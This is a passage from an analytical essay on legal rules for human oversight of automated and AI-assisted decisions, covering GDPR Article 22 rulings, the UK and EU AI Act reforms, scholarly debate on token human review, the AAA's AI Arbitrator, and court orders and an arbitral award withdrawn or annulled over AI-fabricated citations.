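Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a loan or dismissing a worker would normally have such effects, while recommending a film would not.

An organisation may take such a decision only if one of three exceptions applies:

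- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to escape it by having an employee click "approve" on everything. European data protection authorities ruled out this crudest form of evasion in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Token review does not count under the guidelines, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data.

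Michigan's 40,195 automatic findings would clearly have come under Article 22, and the state would have needed a law with proper safeguards to authorise them. It is less clear whether Article 22 would have covered the 22,589 findings that involved an investigator. The investigators may have had authority and training, but the rules they had to follow left them little to decide.

### When the score is the decision

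A lender can refuse a loan based on a credit score it bought from another company. Each company could deny responsibility, the scoring company because it does not decide on the loan, and the lender because an employee signs the refusal letter. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked for the data behind the score, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

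The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had reported that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the person could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

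The lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 can therefore fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender. The ruling did not make credit scores illegal. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the National Law Review.

"Draws strongly" is a sensible test but hard to apply. If a bank follows the score in 98% of cases, its employees may never think about it, or they may be careful and the score may be good. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these possibilities, just as it couldn't show whether Utah's doctors were a real check on the prescription software. It would be more informative to know what else employees look at, and how often they depart from the score when the other evidence contradicts it.

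### Uber's reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved in decisions to close several drivers' accounts. Uber had closed the accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said the decisions were not solely automated because specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed them. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

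The appeal court disagreed, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before dismissing them. It concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and the drivers were entitled to information about how Uber had reached its decisions.

Two aspects of this ruling would have helped in Michigan. The company had to prove that its review was real, which is fair because the company has the records and the driver doesn't. The court also cared whether the reviewers could learn anything beyond what the software had told them. A driver accused of faking trips may have an innocent explanation that isn't in the data. Similarly, in Michigan, 15% of the reversals in the interim report came from contacting claimants and getting new information.

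### What the person must be told

People can't contest a decision without knowing what to dispute. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the CJEU interpreted this phrase in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk.

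The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

Suppose a lender accepts scores of 60 or more and an applicant has 54. If the lender explains, "Without the missed payment in March, you would have scored 64," the applicant knows what to check. If the missed payment belongs to somebody with the same name, the applicant has a good case for challenging the decision. This kind of explanation also works for a neural network, because the lender can change one input and run the network again without knowing how it works inside.

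Its weakness is that many changes may lead to acceptance, and the company chooses which to report. The same applicant might also have passed with a higher income or a different postcode. A company that would rather not discuss postcodes could mention only the missed payment. That explanation would be true but hide the most objectionable part of the score.

The court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law may not rule out disclosure in advance whenever a trade secret is involved. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Eric Loomis lost his challenge to a sentencing score whose formula was secret even from the judge who relied on it. The European procedure at least lets someone outside the company examine the information, but it will work only if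 the authority has staff who can understand it.

### Britain's reform and the EU's proposals

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may take significant decisions by software alone even if none of the three exceptions applies, unless the decision relies on sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

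The Act also writes the test for token human review into law. A decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Someone refused a loan in Britain has practical rights similar to those in the EU. The main difference is that the British rules rely more on people to complain afterwards. Michigan's experience suggests some caution about relying on complaints, since so few people appealed there. The duty to tell people helps, but MiDAS also sent notices, and people can't object if the notice is in an account they don't check.

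In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. The new text would list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A lender, for example, would not have to prove that it needed to use software. These changes were not part of the amendments to the EU's AI Act that became law in July 2026, and the existing Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on them.

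### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight to be arranged in advance for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring and dismissing workers, scoring credit, deciding on public benefits and assisting judges.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also expressly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

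Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The organisation must tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can ask for an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they think it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, so a company can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. However, it does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

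| | GDPR Article 22 | UK replacement | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers decisions with meaningful human involvement | No | No | Yes |
| Covers software that only follows hand-written rules | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Lets the person demand human intervention | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes | No |

The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people (second row). The federal court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and a modern copy of it would probably fall entirely outside the Act. Article 22 would still apply, because it covers automation of any kind.

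Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

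Medical devices and vehicles both come under product safety laws, but the Act's oversight duties will apply directly to some medical devices and not to vehicles. Diagnostic software that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device is high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply to it alongside the medical rules. A patient still can't use Article 86 to ask about a scan, because that article covers only the Act's separate list of sensitive uses. The takeover procedure in a car still comes from vehicle regulations, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new ones. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the same group as vehicles.

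### Does requiring a person make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a bad system by pointing to the employee who checks it, which protects both the agency and the company that sold the system. The employee may then take the blame, as the person nearest to an automated system often does.

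Defendants in two Michigan lawsuits relied on human involvement in their defense. In *Cahoo*, the companies argued that most of the claimants had no injury to sue over, because human examiners had decided their cases. The judge rejected this argument, reasoning that the result was the same whether staff or software applied the rules. In the other lawsuit, the state argued that the dispute was moot because employees now reviewed every finding.

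But MiDAS also counts against Green's argument to some extent. Its worst results came from cases that no person had looked at, and the state had adopted it without a human check to make it seem legitimate. Requiring even mediocre review would probably have spared some people a false accusation.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public can review and approve the plan. He does not conclude that algorithms should run alone. His proposal puts the burden on the institution instead of the employee, but it would also rule out some useful systems, since good evidence about oversight is expensive and often doesn't exist yet.

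### Three ways to put a person in the loop

"Human in the loop" can describe anyone from an employee with a stop button to an expert who works through a case with the software. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate these arrangements with a tool from the theory of computation. An "oracle machine" is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. This gives three types:

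- In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries. The person can stop it but can't change its result.
- In endpoint action, it makes exactly one real query, and the answer is the result.
- In involved interaction, it makes more than one, perhaps with no fixed limit, and keeps computing in between.

When a Michigan claimant had not replied, the rules allowed only one finding, so asking an employee to enter it did not meet the definition of a real query. The employee formally decided the case but could at most have delayed it. Chiodo and colleagues read the SCHUFA case similarly, arguing that the lender's employee formally made the final choice but that automation bias reduced this to trivial monitoring.

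The mathematics does not account for how people cope with the questions. A program that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row could in theory list every combination of answers at the end and ask the person to choose one, but the list would have 2²⁰ entries, more than a million, and nobody could use it. Chiodo and colleagues therefore add five places where oversight can fail: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressure. MiDAS had problems in at least four of them. It couldn't assess intent, it treated silence as guilt, its questionnaire did not warn people of this, and the agency was under financial pressure.

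The classification can be hard to apply. For example, Chiodo and colleagues call Uber's test car in Tempe a case of trivial monitoring, although the operator could steer the car as well as stop it.

They favour involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the program is doing and lets the person bring in other considerations. This creates a trade-off between explainability and responsibility. If a person makes one decision at the end, their contribution is clear, but the software before it is one large black box. Answering 30 questions along the way makes the process easier to follow, but makes it harder to tell which answer, or which piece of software, caused a bad result.

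Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. The program in their model is deterministic, so if the system records every question and answer, an investigator could in principle change one answer, run the program again and see whether the result changes. But a different answer may lead to different later questions, and the investigator must then guess how the person would have answered them. Good records would therefore weaken the trade-off but not remove it. When the cause remains unclear, Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British asbestos cases, in which courts divided liability among several employers by each one's share of the worker's exposure.

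### What defenders of human review reply

The best reply to Green is that human review exposed Michigan's errors. Reviewers who rechecked the findings in 2016 and 2017 reversed about 44,000. They no longer had to accept averaged wages, could consider late evidence, and contacted claimants. This suggests that people can correct a machine if they have different rules and new information, though these reviewers were rechecking old cases under political pressure rather than clearing a daily queue.

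Review can also serve purposes other than catching errors. Someone who is about to lose their income has a claim to be heard by a person who can respond, even if that person rarely changes the decision. This argument supports review only when the reviewer speaks with the person affected.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, accepts much of the criticism but wants to strengthen the duty to oversee instead of abandoning it. Htin argues that laws such as the AI Act require a person to be present without ensuring that the person is capable of the task. This somewhat understates Article 26, which requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. But the Act does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

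Htin would make organisations that use AI responsible for designing the human's task well and training staff on the system's failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both would have to monitor and report failures. Some of these duties look useful, such as making a judge write down reasons before seeing a risk score. Others are more doubtful. Htin would make it a breach of duty to deploy an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without aids such as heat maps, but heat maps did little to help clinicians reject a biased model.

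The legal test behind this proposal is the Hand formula, which American courts often use to define negligence. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. In Michigan's interim review, new information from claimants accounted for 15% of reversals, or about 7% of all the cases reviewed. If a wrongful penalty averaged $5,000 (an invented figure), contacting every claimant first would have prevented about $350 of harm per case. A few phone calls cost far less than that.

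Green and Htin both want evidence that oversight works, but they disagree about when an organisation should have to produce it. Under negligence law, the question usually arises after someone has been harmed and can afford to sue, which took years in Michigan. Green would require the evidence before the system starts. This need not have been expensive for MiDAS. If staff had phoned the claimants in 100 of its proposed fraud findings and asked their employers for weekly wages, an error rate of 85%, or even 44%, would have been obvious.

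## Arbitration awards and judgments drafted by AI

An arbitrator or judge who uses AI to draft a decision starts from a finished text with reasons, which is more persuasive than the software-generated accusations that Michigan's fraud investigators started with.

In arbitration, the two sides in a dispute let a private person, the arbitrator, decide it instead of a court. Courts will normally enforce the arbitrator's decision, which is called an award. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, opened its "AI Arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

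### How the AI Arbitrator works

Both sides must opt in. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a claimant pays $2,500 to file and gets it back if the other side refuses. If their contract already provides for AAA arbitration, the case then goes to an ordinary arbitrator. Otherwise it proceeds roughly as follows, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service's main web page:

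1. Each side uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and each side confirms or corrects the summary.
2. The software writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it.
3. A human arbitrator reads the summary and comments, and edits the software's account of the key issues.
4. The software analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback.
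5. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, then signs it.

The arbitrator can therefore redirect the software before it reaches a result, which Michigan's staff mostly could not do. The parties can also correct the software's misunderstandings of their case, which is a useful check because each party knows best what it argued. But they never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't correct bad inferences it draws from their arguments.

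The rules don't list anything the arbitrator must check before signing. They don't require the arbitrator to read every exhibit, open the cited cases or record what changed. Under the AAA's general guidance, arbitrators should exercise independent judgement and verify AI output against trusted sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). But Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association has published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft.

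The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, except in unusual circumstances. That is probably enough time for a small dispute if the arbitrator has already read the file. After issuing the award, the arbitrator may correct only minor errors, such as typing or arithmetic mistakes. The parties also agree never to call the arbitrator to testify, so a party who suspects that the arbitrator approved the AI's draft without properly reviewing it has little chance of proving it.

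*The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece on the American Arbitration Association's website, responds to this worry by saying that arbitrators will know they are part of an important experiment and be "extra vigilant". That may well be true of the first few cases. If so, those cases will be a poor guide to the hundredth, when the drafts have usually been fine and the arbitrator has stopped expecting errors.

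### Use and results in 2026

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the AI Arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. In mid-May the firm still described it as limited to construction disputes. The association has since opened it to commercial disputes that can be decided on documents alone.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that its AI arbitrator is 20% to 25% faster than ordinary documents-only arbitration and at least 35% cheaper. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave these figures three weeks before the launch, as the result of "early testing". The association's website now presents the same range as "early results".

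The AAA also expects a typical case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. That would cut the time by 40% to 50%. But if both sides use all the time the rules allow, the response and the three main submissions take 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the parties have commented on anything. A case can finish in 45 days only if the parties file early. None of these figures measures whether the awards are correct.

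In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) added a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party submit its own case and receive a non-binding decision based on the same reasoning the AI Arbitrator uses. This could help people settle disputes they would lose. It could also let a party test several versions of its argument and file the one that gets the most favorable decision, so the human arbitrator has another reason to read the underlying documents.

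### Two orders that nobody had checked

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors made by AI. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion included made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named plaintiffs who weren't in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

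Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. In both cases the draft went out before the usual review.

The review never took place in these cases, so they don't show a careful reviewer missing an error. Neals responded by putting his AI policy in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft and requires staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The printouts are a good idea because they make it obvious when somebody has skipped the check.

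Lawyers on the losing side noticed the errors within days in Mississippi and after about three weeks in New Jersey, and the judges could still withdraw the orders. In the AAA's process, the parties see nothing until the award is final, so they can't point out errors while it can still be withdrawn. The AAA could follow some California courts, which give the parties a tentative ruling before the hearing so that they can argue against it. The losing side would complain about almost every draft, which would take time, but it would also look harder for mistakes than anyone else.

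### Challenging an award after the fact

In Quebec, an arbitrator rejected a claim worth millions against a public healthcare body, citing court decisions that did not exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports. On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case of its kind. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, but held that AI must not determine the decision.

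Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI if there were no made-up cases. *LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how hard that is. John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve's online shop, and claimed that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had raised prices. In January 2025 an AAA arbitrator rejected his claims. (This was an ordinary arbitration, before the AI Arbitrator existed.)

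LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing in part that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. Reynolds lists LaPaglia's evidence in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. The 29-page award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and contained facts that were not in the record. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether the award looked AI-written, and ChatGPT answered that the prose suggested it was.

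Valve reasonably denied that any of this proved AI use. People also make factual mistakes and hurry before holidays, and ChatGPT is unreliable at identifying who wrote a text.

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case on 9 December for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding the question. A federal court can hear such a challenge only if the petition itself raises a question of federal law, or if the parties are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages and was awarded nothing. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June. People with small claims, for whom cheap AI drafting makes the most sense, will therefore often have to bring such challenges in state courts.

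David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts can set an award aside if arbitrators exceed their powers, engage in misconduct or show bias, but generally can't examine their reasoning. He doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. The review before signing is therefore almost the only protection against an ordinary mistake.

### Why a finished draft is hard to check

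Someone deciding a case from scratch reads the documents, notices what matters and works towards a result, whereas someone reviewing an AI draft starts with the result and one line of reasoning that leads to it. Even if every sentence is true and every citation real, the draft may leave out a contract clause that would change the outcome, and the reviewer could not detect the omission from the text alone.

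Checking for omissions also takes longer than checking authorities. Suppose a draft cites 20 authorities and the record runs to 600 pages (invented figures). At five minutes each, checking the authorities takes less than two hours. Finding omissions means reading the record, which takes ten hours at a minute a page. That is most of the time the draft was supposed to save. A Mondaq article asks how arbitrators can check the software's output and still keep its speed. For omissions, they probably can't, unless they rely on summaries that the same software wrote.

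A brief in the LaPaglia dispute, excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), cites an 1853 Virginia decision that suggests how a court might treat awards drafted by AI. The arbitrators in that case had appointed other people to examine some accounts and the supporting vouchers, then adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers themselves. The court held that this was sufficient ground to set the award aside. By that standard, whether an arbitrator who uses an AI draft has decided the case depends on whether they checked the draft against the exhibits or only checked that it reads well.

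An arbitrator who reviews AI drafts imperfectly can still make fewer mistakes than one who decides cases alone. Suppose ten of every 100 drafts reach the wrong result, four because of visible errors and six because of omissions. A reviewer who catches only the visible errors leaves six wrong awards. If the same arbitrator would get eight wrong working alone, the parties are better off with the draft. But the software may omit the same kind of thing every time. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA trained its system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, so omissions seem most likely when a contract is unusual.

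One remedy is for the arbitrator to read the file and write down a provisional result before opening the AI's draft. If the arbitrator and the software are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently, and only two results are possible, they will agree in 82 of 100 cases and be right in 81 of those. The arbitrator can then concentrate on the other 18. In practice, their errors will coincide more often than this, because both work from the same submissions. The method saves writing time but not reading time, so it would save less time than advertised.

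### Experiments with AI judges and AI drafts

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, much as law students had, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and ignored precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

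The experiment suggests that the software and the reviewer may tend toward different decisions, which could make a human check valuable. It doesn't establish who decided better. Someone who thinks judges should apply the law as written will prefer the model's decisions, while someone who values mercy may prefer the judges', as with the young offenders in Virginia. The experiment also can't show whether the difference would persist after a judge read the model's draft, because no judge saw one.

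In a 2025 randomised trial closer to everyday drafting, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering, or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster on most tasks and improved much of their work. Students with o1-preview also handed in more made-up material, while those with Vincent AI handed in about as much as those without AI. Looking up real sources therefore seems to help prevent invented citations. But the students were producing their own work. A trial of draft awards would need to give arbitrators some drafts with a decisive clause missing and count how many they corrected.

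### What the guidance requires

Since July 2025, interim guidance has allowed US federal judges and court staff to use AI, but it cautions them against delegating decisions to it and tells them to verify its output. Guidance for judges in England and Wales holds them personally responsible for everything issued in their name. The EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems will also cover some AI used by judges and arbitrators. Elsewhere, the AAA's guidance also requires arbitrators to tell the parties which AI tools they use. These rules would have helped in the New Jersey, Mississippi and Quebec cases. Verification is less likely to catch omissions, because it starts from what the draft contains.

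### May the parties do without a human?

The AAA doesn't offer awards made without a human, but two companies might want one. The case for letting them have it is that arbitration rests on the parties' agreement. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. If two builders would rather have a cheap answer today than a better one in two months, their choice seems to harm no one.

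Schmitz nevertheless thinks such an award might not be enforceable if no human signs off on it. Courts barely review awards, and that deference is easier to justify when an impartial person has considered the case. The parties could avoid the problem by promising in a contract to pay whatever the software calculates. But the winner would then lose the quick route to enforcement that makes an award worth having, and might have to sue for breach if the loser refused to pay.

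Consent also means less when one side writes the contract. LaPaglia's arbitration took place under Steam's standard subscriber agreement, and the AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes eventually. A worker who has to accept a machine's decision in advance to get a job chooses less freely than two companies that agree to one after a dispute over an invoice. It would be reasonable to enforce the companies' choice but let the worker insist on a human arbitrator.

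In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton warns that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state policies that interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration. A state might therefore be unable to protect workers unless Congress changes the law or the Supreme Court rules that arbitration requires a human.
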